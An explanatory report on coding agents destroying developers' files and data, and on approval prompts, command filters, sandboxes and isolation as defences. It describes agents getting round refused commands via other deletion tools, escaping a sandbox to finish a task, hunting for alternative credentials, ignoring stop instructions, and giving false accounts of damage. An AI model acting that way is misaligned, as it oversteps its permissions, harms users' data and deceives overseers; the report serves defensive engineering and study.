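# How developers isolate coding agents to limit damage from destructive commands

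## What a coding agent can destroy on a developer's machine

A coding agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly reads and edits files and runs commands to finish a software task. Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples, and millions of people use such agents. A developer types a request such as "fix the failing test" or "clean up this old project", and the agent carries it out, usually on the developer's own computer.

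Most of what a coding agent does on a developer's machine is harmless, but some commands have erased home directories, days of unsaved programming work and live databases. In this report, a destructive command is one that deletes or overwrites data the developer wanted to keep, whatever the agent was trying to do. Nearly all the cases below began with an ordinary request and involved no attacker. Developers have responded by limiting what the agent can touch, giving it a separate copy of the project to work on, and keeping copies from which they can restore lost files.

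### How an agent runs a command

A language model only produces text, so a surrounding program, called the harness, opens and deletes files for it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 290 public reports of agents misusing files, describes the resulting cycle, called the agent loop. The harness sends the model the developer's request and a list of tools, which are actions the harness can perform. The model replies with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives the details of the action. The harness performs the action and sends the result back to the model, which writes the next call. The loop continues until the task is finished or the developer stops it, sometimes after hundreds of rounds.

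Suppose a developer asks an agent to clean up an old project. The model might first request a list of the files in the folder, so the harness runs `ls` and returns the file names. The model might then request `rm -r build`, which deletes a folder called "build". The harness runs that too, but `rm` prints nothing when it succeeds, so the model gets the same blank result whether the command deleted temporary files or ten years of photographs.

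Harnesses have their own tools for reading and editing files, but the shell matters most here. A shell is a program that interprets typed commands and starts the programs they name. With a shell, an agent can run anything the developer could type, including tests, installers and database clients, which is much of what makes agents useful. Many harnesses can show an approval prompt before running a command, but many developers turn these prompts off. Practitioners call this "YOLO mode".

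When a program tries to delete a file, the operating system checks which user account the program runs under, not whether a person or a model wrote the command. The developer starts the agent from their own account, so the agent's commands run with the developer's permissions. *Coding Agent Horror Stories* (2026), a series by Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, describes this as "the agent runs as you".

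In October 2025, a developer named Mike Wolak reported that Claude Code had run `rm -rf` on an Ubuntu installation, starting from the root of the file system, the folder that contains everything else. According to Docker, the logs showed thousands of "Permission denied" messages for system folders such as `/bin` and `/etc`, which an ordinary account cannot delete. Every file that belonged to Wolak's account was gone, while the files that the operating system protected were ones that a fresh installation would have replaced. macOS has some extra protections for personal data, but in the forum post *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command (‘rm -rf ~’) During Development Session*, a Mac user reported that these blocked only some of the deletions and that personal files still disappeared.

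An agent's reach, which practitioners often call its "blast radius", is everything it can change or delete, both on the machine and through the passwords and keys it can use from there. Unless the developer or the harness restricts it, the agent can change or delete anything the developer can.

### Two deleted home directories

On December 8, 2025, a Reddit user posted that Claude Code had wiped their Mac. They had asked it to clean up packages in an old project. Afterwards Claude went through the user's log to find out what had happened, and Willison (2025) quoted its answer, which includes the command in full:

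`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first word, `rm`, is the standard Unix program for deleting files, and it does not move them to the Trash. The `r` in `-rf` stands for "recursive", so when a target is a folder, `rm` deletes everything inside it, at any depth. The `f` stands for "force", which turns off the program's own requests for confirmation. The rest of the line is a list of targets separated by spaces. `tests/`, `patches/` and `plan/` do not begin with a slash, so they refer to folders inside the current folder, presumably the old project, and up to this point the command is a plausible clean-up.

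A space and `~/` come next. When an unquoted word is `~` or starts with `~/`, the shell replaces the tilde with the path of the user's home directory before it starts the command. That directory holds the Desktop, the Documents folder and nearly everything else a person keeps on a computer. For a user called Sam, `rm` receives `/Users/sam/` as its fourth target, with nothing to distinguish it from the other three.

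The space before `~/` mattered more than the trailing slash, which Docker's retelling gives as the cause, since `~` on its own would have done the same damage. Without the space, the last target would have been `plan/~/`, and the shell doesn't expand a tilde in the middle of a word. `rm` would then have looked for a folder named `~` inside `plan`, probably found none, and stopped.

According to Docker, the user lost the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, application data, and the Keychain, where macOS stores passwords. Losing the Keychain logged the user out of their applications, including Claude Code. Recovery software could not restore the files, because modern solid-state drives clear the space that deleted files occupied.

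There are reasons to doubt this story. Docker has a product to sell, and the request it prints is a reconstruction. Some commenters in a Hacker News discussion, which frontpage reproduces, doubted that the incident had happened. Another quoted the Reddit user as saying that they had been using "yolo mode", so the agent would not have asked for approval before running the command. Even if the story is false, anyone who runs that command on a Mac without further protection will lose most of their home directory.

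The other case, GitHub issue 12637, is ten days older. It was filed against Claude Code on November 28, 2025, and concerns a folder named `~` that the agent had earlier created by mistake. The mistake is easy to make because the tilde is a shell convention, and many other programs treat it as an ordinary character. If one of them receives the path `~/notes` without a shell to translate it, it may create a folder called `~` in the current folder and put `notes` inside.

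The agent later tried to remove the stray folder. According to Docker, it ran `rm -rf ~`, and the shell replaced the tilde with the path of the home directory, so `rm` received that path instead of the folder's name. Running `rm -rf ./~`, where the dot means the current folder, or putting the tilde in quotation marks would have avoided this, because the shell would have left the tilde as it was. The exact command is less certain than in the December case, since the one-line summary of the issue by Zhong and colleagues includes an asterisk. In both accounts, the loss was caused by shell expansion, the replacement of a shorthand with a full path.

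The December command included a target that nobody wanted to delete, while in November the intended target was right but written incorrectly. The November mistake is probably harder for a person to catch, because a developer who has just seen a junk folder called `~` in a file listing might well approve `rm -rf ~`.

Newer models have made similar mistakes. In July 2026 OpenAI looked into a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted files unexpectedly. The shell keeps the path of the home directory in a variable called `$HOME`. According to Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on Codex, the model would try to point `$HOME` at a temporary folder and then delete the real home directory by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026). Sottiaux did not explain the step in between. One possibility is that a clean-up command ran in a new shell and picked up the original value, because a changed variable lasts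 only as long as the shell that holds it. Sottiaux said the deletions happened most often when users had given Codex full access and were running it without a sandbox.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in his home directory when a second agent that was reviewing the work expanded `$HOME` wrongly and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`. He stopped the command before it deleted the rest.

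### Four kinds of loss

How bad a deletion is depends on where else the data is stored. To recover lost work, programmers usually turn first to git, a program that records successive versions of a project. A repository is a project folder that includes this record, which git keeps in a hidden subfolder called `.git`. Each recorded version is a commit, and a branch is a named line of commits that lets people develop different changes in parallel. The working files are the ones the developer and the agent edit, and changes to them enter the record only when someone commits them. Untracked files are those nobody has yet told git to record. Ignored files are those the developer has told git to leave out by listing them in `.gitignore`. As Zhong and colleagues point out, these are often large files or sensitive ones, such as files of passwords. A remote is a copy of the repository stored elsewhere,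 typically on a service such as GitHub, and it receives new commits only when someone sends ("pushes") them.

The most exposed data is uncommitted work, meaning changes to the working files since the last commit, plus anything untracked or ignored. Git commands often cause the damage. Zhong and colleagues list a case in which Claude Code ran `git reset --hard origin/main`, which makes the tracked working files match the version last fetched from the remote. It destroyed two days of uncommitted work on infrastructure code. In another case, Google's Gemini CLI ran the same kind of reset together with `git clean`, which deletes untracked files, and destroyed 11.5 hours of work. Programmers routinely use both commands to tidy up, and a filter that looks only for `rm` would miss them.

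An agent can also delete the repository's history, because `.git` is an ordinary folder. In one report from the same list, Claude Code ran `rm -rf` from the top of the repository instead of from a build subfolder, destroying `.git` and at least 76 unpushed commits. The agent then discarded all the code while trying to recover it. A remote copy would have limited the loss, but an agent that can push can also damage the remote. In another report, Claude Code rewrote the commits on a different contributor's branch and force-pushed them to the remote.

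Agents can also destroy files outside the project, which git does not track. The two home directories are examples. In another case, Codex deleted personal photographs from a different drive over two days, despite written instructions to delete only within the project. Files can be lost even when the agent appears to have been careful. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office tasks, copied 110 legal documents before deleting the originals. But the originals were iCloud placeholders, which take up no disk space until someone opens them, so the copies were empty and the documents were lost.

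An agent can also destroy data on remote services if the developer's machine holds a credential for them, meaning a password, key or token that grants access. A backup of the machine does not restore data stored only on those services. In July 2026, the developer Bruno Lemos wrote that GPT-5.6 had deleted an entire production database, the one that serves real customers, according to it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure*. The user lasertiger makes a similar complaint about the later GPT-6 Sol in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers* and puts the cost at over $10,000. Both are users' own accounts. The cause can also be disputed. Amazon's agent Kiro reportedly deleted a production environment in December 2025, but Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and called the involvement of AI a coincidence.

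### Three questions to ask of any setup

The damage an agent can do depends first on what it can reach. In the December case, it could reach everything in the user's home directory, although its task concerned only three folders. If the agent had run in an environment where `~` pointed to an empty folder, the same command would have done no harm outside the project. Such restrictions are called isolation when something other than the model enforces them, so that they hold whatever command the model writes.

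The damage also depends on what the developer can undo. `rm` has no undo, and neither does `git reset --hard` for uncommitted changes, so recovery depends on what the developer or an automatic tool saved before the command ran, and how recently. Someone who commits every twenty minutes can lose at most twenty minutes of edits to a bad reset, as long as the Git history survives.

A backup helps only if the agent cannot delete it too. The 76 commits recorded past work, but they were stored in the folder that the agent deleted. An agent could also delete backups on a drive that stays plugged in if the developer's account can write to it. Joey Kudish, another developer whose home directory GPT-5.6 began to delete in the summer of 2026, had backups that survived and was able to recover, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*.

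## Approval prompts and isolation compared

Developers have four ways to stop a command like `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, which erased a home directory in December 2025. They can tell the model beforehand not to delete anything outside the project, have the harness check the text of each command against a list of patterns, or have the harness prompt them for approval. They can also run the agent in isolation, so that the real home directory is out of reach whatever the model writes. Many developers combine these methods, but they disagree about which one to rely on. Some read every command, while others isolate the agent, turn off the prompts and work on something else.

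### Instructions and filters

With almost no effort, a developer can add an instruction like "never delete files outside this folder" to the request, or to a project file such as `CLAUDE.md` that the harness passes to the model. But no program enforces the instruction. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns that instructions shape what the model attempts but don't change what the harness allows.

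Zhong and colleagues found that agents failed to follow instructions in 56 of their 290 reports. In 38 of them, the model disregarded an instruction it still had. In 28, the harness had dropped the developer's rule while condensing a long conversation to fit the amount of text the model can take in. Some reports involved both problems. A better model might follow instructions more faithfully, but it can't follow one it no longer receives. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

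Instructions are also a poor defence against slips. The `~/` in the December command looks like a slip, since cleaning up an old project doesn't require deleting a home directory. A rule against deleting home directories can change what the model plans to do, but its plan here was probably fine.

With a filter, the harness compares the text of a command with a set of patterns, then runs the command, refuses it or asks the developer. According to Zhong and colleagues, Codex and the Copilot agent in Visual Studio Code each come with about 120 such rules, and Claude Code with about 150. A filter does not depend on the model's cooperation, and it can stay in force when the developer has turned prompts off. Anthropic notes that in Claude Code, a rule that forbids a command applies in every mode. A rule against `rm` would have blocked the December command.

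It would also have blocked the deletion of the three project folders, which was presumably part of the job, and an agent that meets a refusal will often look for another way to finish. Zhong and colleagues mention `unlink`, `find -delete` and Python's `os.remove`, which all delete files without starting the command with `rm`. A rule against `rm` in Claude Code also doesn't match the same program when the agent calls it by its full path or through a second shell, so Anthropic tells users not to treat such a rule as a security boundary.

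Listing the commands an agent may run, instead of those it may not, still leaves gaps because a single permitted command can do very different things. `devbox run` starts a program inside a development environment, so a rule that allows every command starting with those words also allows `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes the current folder. An agent allowed to run a project's tests can run any code they contain, including code it wrote a minute earlier. Zhong and colleagues count 52 reports in which a filter failed because it checked a command's text but missed its effect. In 77 reports, restrictions covered the harness's own file tools but not the shell, so the agent could use `cat` to read a forbidden file or `rm` to delete it.

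### The case for reading every command

An approval prompt leaves the decision to the person who knows what they wanted. Some developers consider this enough protection. In *Claude CLI deleted my home directory Wiped my whole Mac*, a Hacker News thread about the December case, one commenter says it is as simple as reading and confirming what the agent does. Another never lets an agent delete anything. When the agent wants to clean up a folder, they read the command and run it by hand, which they admit is tedious. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed a practitioner with a similar habit, who asks why the agent wants to delete something and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete it themselves.

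A person reviewing approval prompts can distinguish a wanted deletion from an unwanted one in the same folder, which a sandbox can't do. They can also stop a command aimed at a production database, which restrictions on the developer's own files would not affect. Reading commands requires no setup, and a careful reader would very likely have noticed the `~/` at the end of the December command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announces an automatic replacement for prompts but still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

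Approval depends on the user being able to tell from the prompt what a command will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how agent products ask for permission and finds that most prompts show only the raw command on a single line. Prompts for file edits are often more helpful because they show the old and new text together. Zhong and colleagues attribute 31 of their reports partly to uninformative prompts. For instance, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it also approves everything in the script. A prompt that shows `rm -rf "$HOME"` does not show which folder `$HOME` currently refers to, and confusion over this led to the GPT-5.6 deletions of July 2026.

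The options in an approval prompt can be as hard to judge as the command itself. In an example from the same study, a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. The prompt displayed a chain of shell commands that checked for the file, edited it and searched it afterwards. One option was to approve the chain and stop being asked about `sed -i`, which rewrites files in place. A user who chose that option would have approved later `sed -i` edits as well as the one-word replacement.

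Refusing a request stops a command but not necessarily the plan behind it. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several requests from Codex while debugging. After a while the agent stopped asking and carried on working. It may have found an acceptable alternative, but the practitioner could not tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had tried to set.

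### Approval fatigue

The more serious objection to approval prompts is that people lose attention as they answer one after another, and stop reading them. This approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, and the company's usage data showed that people approved about 93% of prompts. In August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

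A high approval rate alone proves little, since most commands are harmless. To test whether people were attentive, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

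Developers may well do better than this on their own machines, since the testers worked in an environment made for the study and had no files of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the result while promoting an alternative to prompts. But even people who caught three times as many dangerous commands would have approved more than half of them.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may deserve rejection more often, or users may review them more carefully because a plan comes up once and is easier to read than the shell commands that appear every few seconds.

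Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt that showing people fewer approval prompts helps them block unwanted actions. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. Another set rules in advance for categories such as deleting or spending, choosing between "allow", "ask" and "never". The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the share of unwanted actions blocked was about 20 percentage points lower in this group. Its members had mostly chosen "ask", and participants approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. The result may not apply to developers who see several hundred prompts, but it suggests that people can approve a bad action long before they are exhausted.

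By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without an approval prompt. Many of these rules covered every Python or Node command, which in practice is close to allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off entirely.

Anthropic's response is auto mode, in which a second model, called a classifier, reviews commands in the user's place. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026. In the test with planted commands, it blocked 89%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly flagged the danger but wrongly treated the user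 as having consented. For example, a user might have asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes) without agreeing to a force-push that overwrites the remote copy. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step back for users who do read every command.

Auto mode reviews commands better than most tired people do, but it still judges them one at a time and will sometimes be wrong. When it mistakenly approves a destructive command, that command runs with access to everything the agent can reach.

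### The case for isolation without prompts

In *Living dangerously with Claude*, a talk to Claude Code enthusiasts, Willison argued both that people should always turn approval prompts off and that they never should. He was getting enormous value from agents with few restrictions but was deeply worried about what they might do. Developers use isolation to try to keep that value without most of the worry. An approval prompt controls whether a command runs, while isolation limits what the command can affect once it does, so isolation still works when nobody catches a bad command.

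*Sandboxing for YOLO Safety* (2026), a developer's blog post, complains that configuring permissions is tedious and that approving them ruins much of the benefit of having an agent work while the developer does something else. The post also suggests that by the summer of 2026 harnesses had become very good at keeping agents inside the project even without prompts, though it still recommends a sandbox. GPT-5.6 deleted home directories that same summer, which is hard to reconcile with the post's view of harnesses.

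A sandbox can reduce approval prompts even for developers who keep them on. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) presented Claude Code's built-in sandbox partly as a remedy for approval fatigue. Commands in the sandbox can read files, but they can write only inside the project folder, and by default they can't use the network. Within those limits, the agent runs largely without asking. Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use in 2025.

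The 84% figure measures the drop in approval prompts, not in harm. If a developer used to see 100 prompts and now sees 16, some of the 84 that no longer appear may have been for commands like `git reset --hard`, which can destroy work without affecting anything outside the project folder.

Turning prompts off completely is a bigger step. The argument that it is safe inside isolation has four premises:

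1. Everything valuable lies outside the boundary.
2. The boundary holds.
3. No credential inside the boundary reaches beyond it.
4. Whatever lies inside the boundary can be restored.

If all four are true, no command the agent runs can permanently destroy anything, so an approval prompt adds little protection. This argument covers only destruction, not a stolen password, which no backup can make secret again, or bad code that the developer later accepts.

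The premise that everything valuable lies outside the isolated environment is almost never strictly true, because the agent needs access to the project it is working on. Claude Cowork, for example, runs commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The commands can access the folder that the user selected and very little else on the host, but they can still damage what is in that folder. A developer can keep everything the task doesn't require out of the environment. Much more is at risk when someone shares a whole home directory with it to save time, or opens a folder that holds several projects. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent an entire workspace to change a single project, and the agent changed other projects too.

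An isolation boundary can have gaps by design as well as flaws in its software. The sandbox built into Claude Code applies to shell commands, but the harness's own file tools run directly on the host, as do hooks, which are scripts that the harness starts automatically. Anthropic therefore says that the built-in sandbox is not enough for fully unattended work, and that sessions without approval prompts belong in an environment that encloses the whole harness. Some harnesses offer to rerun a command outside the sandbox when it fails inside, which brings back approval fatigue for commands that would run without the sandbox's protection. Anthropic has also seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task. An agent that can write to the harness's configuration files can add a hook that runs outside the sandbox the next time the developer starts the harness.

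The premise about credentials is easy to overlook, because a token for a remote server works just as well from inside a perfect boundary. Anthropic's internal log of agent mistakes includes cases where an agent deleted remote git branches after misreading an instruction and where one tried to alter the structure of a production database. In another example, an agent met a login error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens that might work. So the premise is false if any usable credential is inside the boundary, even one that nobody meant the agent to have.

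Restoring data inside the isolated environment requires a recent copy that the agent can't delete and someone who notices the loss in time. Among the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell when users noticed the harm, 10% involved a delay. The agent often doesn't help users notice. Where its reaction was known, it continued as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%. By the time someone notices, a backup that keeps only the latest version may already contain the damage.

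These conditions are demanding, and missing even one of the four can defeat the isolation. A single leftover token can be enough to lose a database. Still, they are more manageable than reviewing every command. A reviewer has to catch the bad command whenever one appears, perhaps among several hundred in a session, and the evidence is that people get worse at this as they go. With isolation, a developer can do most of the work of checking the boundary, its credentials and its backups once, before the agent starts.

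### What 290 public reports can and cannot show

The study by Zhong and colleagues is the best available record of how these protections fail. They collected 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026, covering 13 harnesses: 205 from GitHub issues, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. They left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its labels.

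The 290 included 158 incidents with confirmed harm and 49 exploits, in which someone had demonstrated a way to attack an agent. The other 83 described weaknesses not shown to cause harm, so the figures for consequences cover only the 207 incidents and exploits. Agents overwrote or otherwise wrongly wrote to files in 44% of these, deleted files in 39%, and leaked secrets in 17%. The wrongful writes are a further problem for anyone who relies on watching for `rm`, because an agent can destroy a source file just as thoroughly by replacing it with a short placeholder.

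In 42% of cases, the harm extended outside the project: to system files in 15%, the user's other files in 14% and secrets in 13%. A boundary around the project might have prevented much of this, although some of it happened during work that required outside files. For example, one agent corrupted a settings file while installing an add-on and then deleted the file. In the remaining 58% of cases, the damage was inside the project, where nearly every form of isolation lets the agent write, so the outcome depends on whether the developer can restore the files.

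Among cases with a known outcome, 40% involved permanent loss (23% total and 17% partial). Another 31% were easy to reverse, for instance with a git command, and 29% took substantial effort to reverse.

The researchers found a fault in the harness in 218 of the 290 reports, a mistake by the model in 168, and a problem with user review in 105. Many reports had more than one cause. In 80 reports, users had let actions through automatically, sometimes by turning prompts off. In 41, a sandbox either blocked legitimate work or left important files exposed. The researchers' remedy is YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them.

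Public reports can't give a failure rate because they supply neither the total number of failures nor the number of attempts. The failures that are reported are also unrepresentative. People who quickly restore a file have little reason to write about it, so the true share of unrecoverable losses is probably lower than 40%. Losses that nobody notices also go unreported. Because most of the reports come from GitHub, tools whose users report problems there will appear more often, so the 97 reports about Claude Code and the 28 about Copilot do not show which is safer.

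The study can't settle the dispute over approval prompts. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports, but this would be evidence for running without prompts only if developers worked with and without them equally often, and nobody knows the proportions.

### What developers say they do

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September about their own habits. They recruited respondents mainly through LinkedIn and the paid survey platform Prolific. The most common safeguard, used by 63%, was requiring approval or a warning before risky actions, while 53% restricted what the agent could access. The survey did not establish how they restricted access, which could range from using a virtual machine to changing a few settings, so the 53% figure does not measure how many developers use isolation.

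The approvals were often less careful than the 63% suggests. Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action, including running destructive commands, reading secrets and using the internet. For at least one type, 64% of developers often gave approval without close review, which can be reasonable when the action is familiar and harmless. The rate was almost the same, 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was 70% among those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents and 43% among those who had not. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both what they had heard and how carefully they approved actions.

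Developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

Developers who gave their agents more freedom approved more casually, as the isolation argument recommends, but Wu and colleagues found no significant evidence that they also restricted access more tightly, as it requires. The researchers tested 110 pairings of autonomy in a kind of work with use of a safeguard, and none showed a significant relationship. With only 203 people, the survey could have missed a weak tendency, but it would probably have detected a strong habit of compensating for freedom with protection.

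The study by Salerno and colleagues, published in October 2026, combined 18 interviews with a survey of 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike: "So after that, I stopped caring." The survey answers are self-reported, so respondents were probably less careful than they said.

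In the survey, 69.2% of respondents were less willing to grant permission for deletion than for other actions, and 23.4% said they would never grant it. When the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment, 82.2% were more willing to give permission. Several interviewees also said they paid less attention to requests there. That is sensible if the isolation works, but if someone has left a production token inside the environment, the developer is less likely to be watching when the agent uses it.

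## Process sandboxes, containers and dev containers

Separate user accounts, process sandboxes, containers and dev containers can isolate an agent without a second computer or a second operating system. They rely on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's request to delete a file and can deny it. They either make the kernel of the host (the developer's own computer) deny the request, or hide the file from the agent so that the command deletes something else or nothing. A flaw in the host's kernel could defeat any of them, which is why some developers prefer a virtual machine with its own kernel.

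### What the kernel checks

On Linux, a program deletes a file by having the kernel remove the file's name from its folder. According to the Linux man-pages' *unlink(2)*, the account running the program must have permission to write to that folder. The file's own permissions don't matter. If a developer marks a file as read-only, the agent can't edit it directly but can still delete it, and `rm -rf` does so without a confirmation prompt.

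The kernel also blocks deletion of files on a read-only mount, even by administrators. Mounting a folder or disk attaches it somewhere in the tree of folders, and the same files can be writable in one place and read-only in another. The kernel won't delete a folder that serves as a mount point, but it can still delete the folder's contents.

The December 2025 command that erased a home directory passed all these checks because the user's account could write to that directory and nothing in it was read-only.

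### A separate user account

The lightest boundary is a second account on the same computer, from which the developer runs the agent. With ordinary permissions on the developer's folders, the kernel won't let that account delete anything in them. The shell also expands `~/` to the new account's home folder, such as `/home/agent/`, so `rm -rf ~/` deletes little besides the agent's own settings.

The project folder is harder to set up because both accounts have to write to it. They usually share it through a group that both belong to. But write access to a folder also lets an account delete the files in it, so the agent can delete the developer's files. On Linux, setting the sticky bit on a shared folder lets only the owner of a file or of the folder delete the file. This works well for temporary files but badly for a project, because git replaces a file by deleting the old version, so the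 agent could no longer switch branches. In practice, a separate account mainly protects files outside the project.

Developers can combine a separate user account with heavier isolation, such as a container. *Steerability via constraints* (2026), a paper on overseeing coding agents, describes an agent that runs under its own account inside a container. The account gets access to the graphics card for one session at a time, and a script revokes that access when the session ends.

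### Process sandboxes

A process sandbox leaves the agent in the developer's account but restricts that one program and everything it starts. Restricting the programs it starts matters because a single command often starts many others. The programming blog Arrange Act Assert points out that a person who approves `npm install` judges only that command, while a sandbox limits the whole chain of programs that follows.

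On a Mac, harnesses usually sandbox commands with Seatbelt, which is part of macOS. The harness supplies rules, such as one that lets a command write only inside the project, and macOS checks each attempted write or deletion against them. Forbidden attempts fail with the message "Operation not permitted".

On Linux, many harnesses use bubblewrap, a small program that gives a command its own private arrangement of mounts. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) explains how OpenAI's Codex uses it. Codex mounts the entire file system as read-only, then adds writable mounts for the folders the agent may change. If the agent tries to delete a photograph outside those folders, the kernel blocks the deletion because the file is on a read-only mount, even though the account would normally have permission. The developer's other programs are unaffected because they still use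 the ordinary mounts. Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* uses the same two mechanisms on Mac and Linux.

Landlock is built into the Linux kernel and lets a program give up some of its own rights. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2022) lists separate rights for removing files, removing empty folders and writing to files. The kernel allows a deletion only if both the Landlock rules and the ordinary account permissions allow it. Neither the program nor any program it starts can lift these restrictions later. Cutting a file to zero length is a separate right that Landlock could not restrict until its third version, so on older kernels an agent with supposedly read-only access could still empty a file.

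Firejail is a Linux program that packages several kernel features into profiles for particular applications. In *AI Agents Deleting Home Folders?*, Cahill responds to the December case with a profile for the editor VS Code. It hides the developer's home folder except for `~/projects`, the editor's own settings and the shell's start-up files. The developer starts the whole editor through Firejail, so the profile also restricts agents that run as extensions. To test it, Cahill asked an agent to read a file elsewhere in the home folder, and the attempt failed.

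In Cahill's sandbox, `rm -rf ~/` could still delete every project, because `rm` empties a folder before removing it and would try to delete everything visible in the home folder. Cahill acknowledges that the agent can delete anything in `~/projects`, but the claim that the kernel would block `rm -rf ~/` is only partly true. The same problem affects most process sandboxes, because developers usually keep their projects somewhere under the home folder. A sandbox that allowed writes only to the current project would have protected the December user's Desktop, Documents and Keychain, but the command could still have deleted the whole project instead of just three folders inside it.

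Cahill's profile also shows how easy these settings are to get wrong. Two of its lines are supposed to block D-Bus, which Linux programs use to send each other requests. Both begin with `ignore`, which in a Firejail profile means "skip this restriction", so they leave D-Bus open. Schmidt (2026), in *How to Run Claude Code in YOLO Mode Without Losing Your Credentials*, complains that the light sandboxes are so fiddly that people who configure them by hand will probably make mistakes. Schmidt is building an alternative, but Cahill's two lines support the complaint.

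*Sandlock* (2026) argues that Linux already has the building blocks for sandboxing and that the hard part is deciding which one should enforce which rule. Its sandbox uses Landlock for rules that stay fixed during a run, such as which folders a command may write to. It uses seccomp, which intercepts requests to the kernel, for decisions that depend on what the command is doing at the time. The sandbox can also undo a command's changes to files, which most sandboxes can't do.

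### Which agents include a sandbox

Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven harnesses, mostly in their July 2026 releases. Only three contained or came with an operating-system sandbox for the developer's own machine.

| Isolation | Harnesses |
| :- | :- |
| Built-in sandbox for macOS, Linux and Windows | Codex, Gemini CLI |
| Sandbox that the user has to turn on | Claude Code |
| Commands can run in a container or another separate environment | OpenHands, Mini-SWE-Agent, Hermes |
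| No sandbox | Aider, Mistral Vibe, Pi, OpenCode, OpenClaw |

Mistral Vibe does offer a separate working copy of the project, but this doesn't restrict what a command can reach.

An agent's defaults matter as much as its features. Codex uses its sandbox unless the user turns it off, as many of those whose home directories were deleted in July 2026 had done. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user runs `/sandbox` or changes a setting. The study's comparison gives no default for Gemini CLI. OpenCode has no sandbox and allows nearly every action inside the project without asking.

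Hermes is among the largest harnesses but has no operating-system sandbox. The researchers had expected larger projects to be the ones with sandboxes, since a sandbox takes thousands of lines of code. Pi deliberately leaves one out because a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary," though users can add one as an extension. The worry is legitimate, but it's a better argument for describing a sandbox accurately than for leaving home directories exposed.

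### Shell commands or the whole agent

A boundary can enclose only the agent's shell commands, or the harness and everything it starts. Claude Code's built-in sandbox encloses only the commands.

Sandboxed commands can write to the project, a temporary folder and any other folders the user has added. In all these folders, Anthropic protects files that could run code later, such as Claude Code's settings, the shell's start-up files and the scripts that git runs automatically. The rest of the `.git` folder stays writable, because otherwise the agent couldn't commit. An `rm -rf` run from the top of the repository, like the one that destroyed 76 unpushed commits, would therefore still delete any commits that hadn't been pushed.

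Like the harness's file tools and hooks, tool servers run outside the shell sandbox. These servers are separate programs that give the agent extra actions, such as searching a database, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). They run with the developer's full access, so a server with a tool for deleting files can delete any file the developer could. The file tools are less worrying because they can't start other programs and Claude Code checks them against its permission rules, but only those rules prevent them from overwriting a file in another project.

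Developers who want the boundary to cover everything can start Claude Code through Anthropic's sandbox runtime with the command `srt claude`. It uses Seatbelt or bubblewrap, like the built-in sandbox, but applies the restrictions to the entire process. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes it as a research preview and points out several catches:

- Claude Code has to write to its own settings folder, so the user must allow this and then separately forbid changes to the files that could start unsandboxed programs in the next session.
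- On a Mac, the runtime checks protected files whenever something tries to write to them. On Linux, it makes the list once at launch, so the list doesn't cover a repository that the agent clones later.
- If the usual settings file is missing, the runtime starts anyway with very strict defaults. A successful start doesn't prove that it has read the developer's settings.

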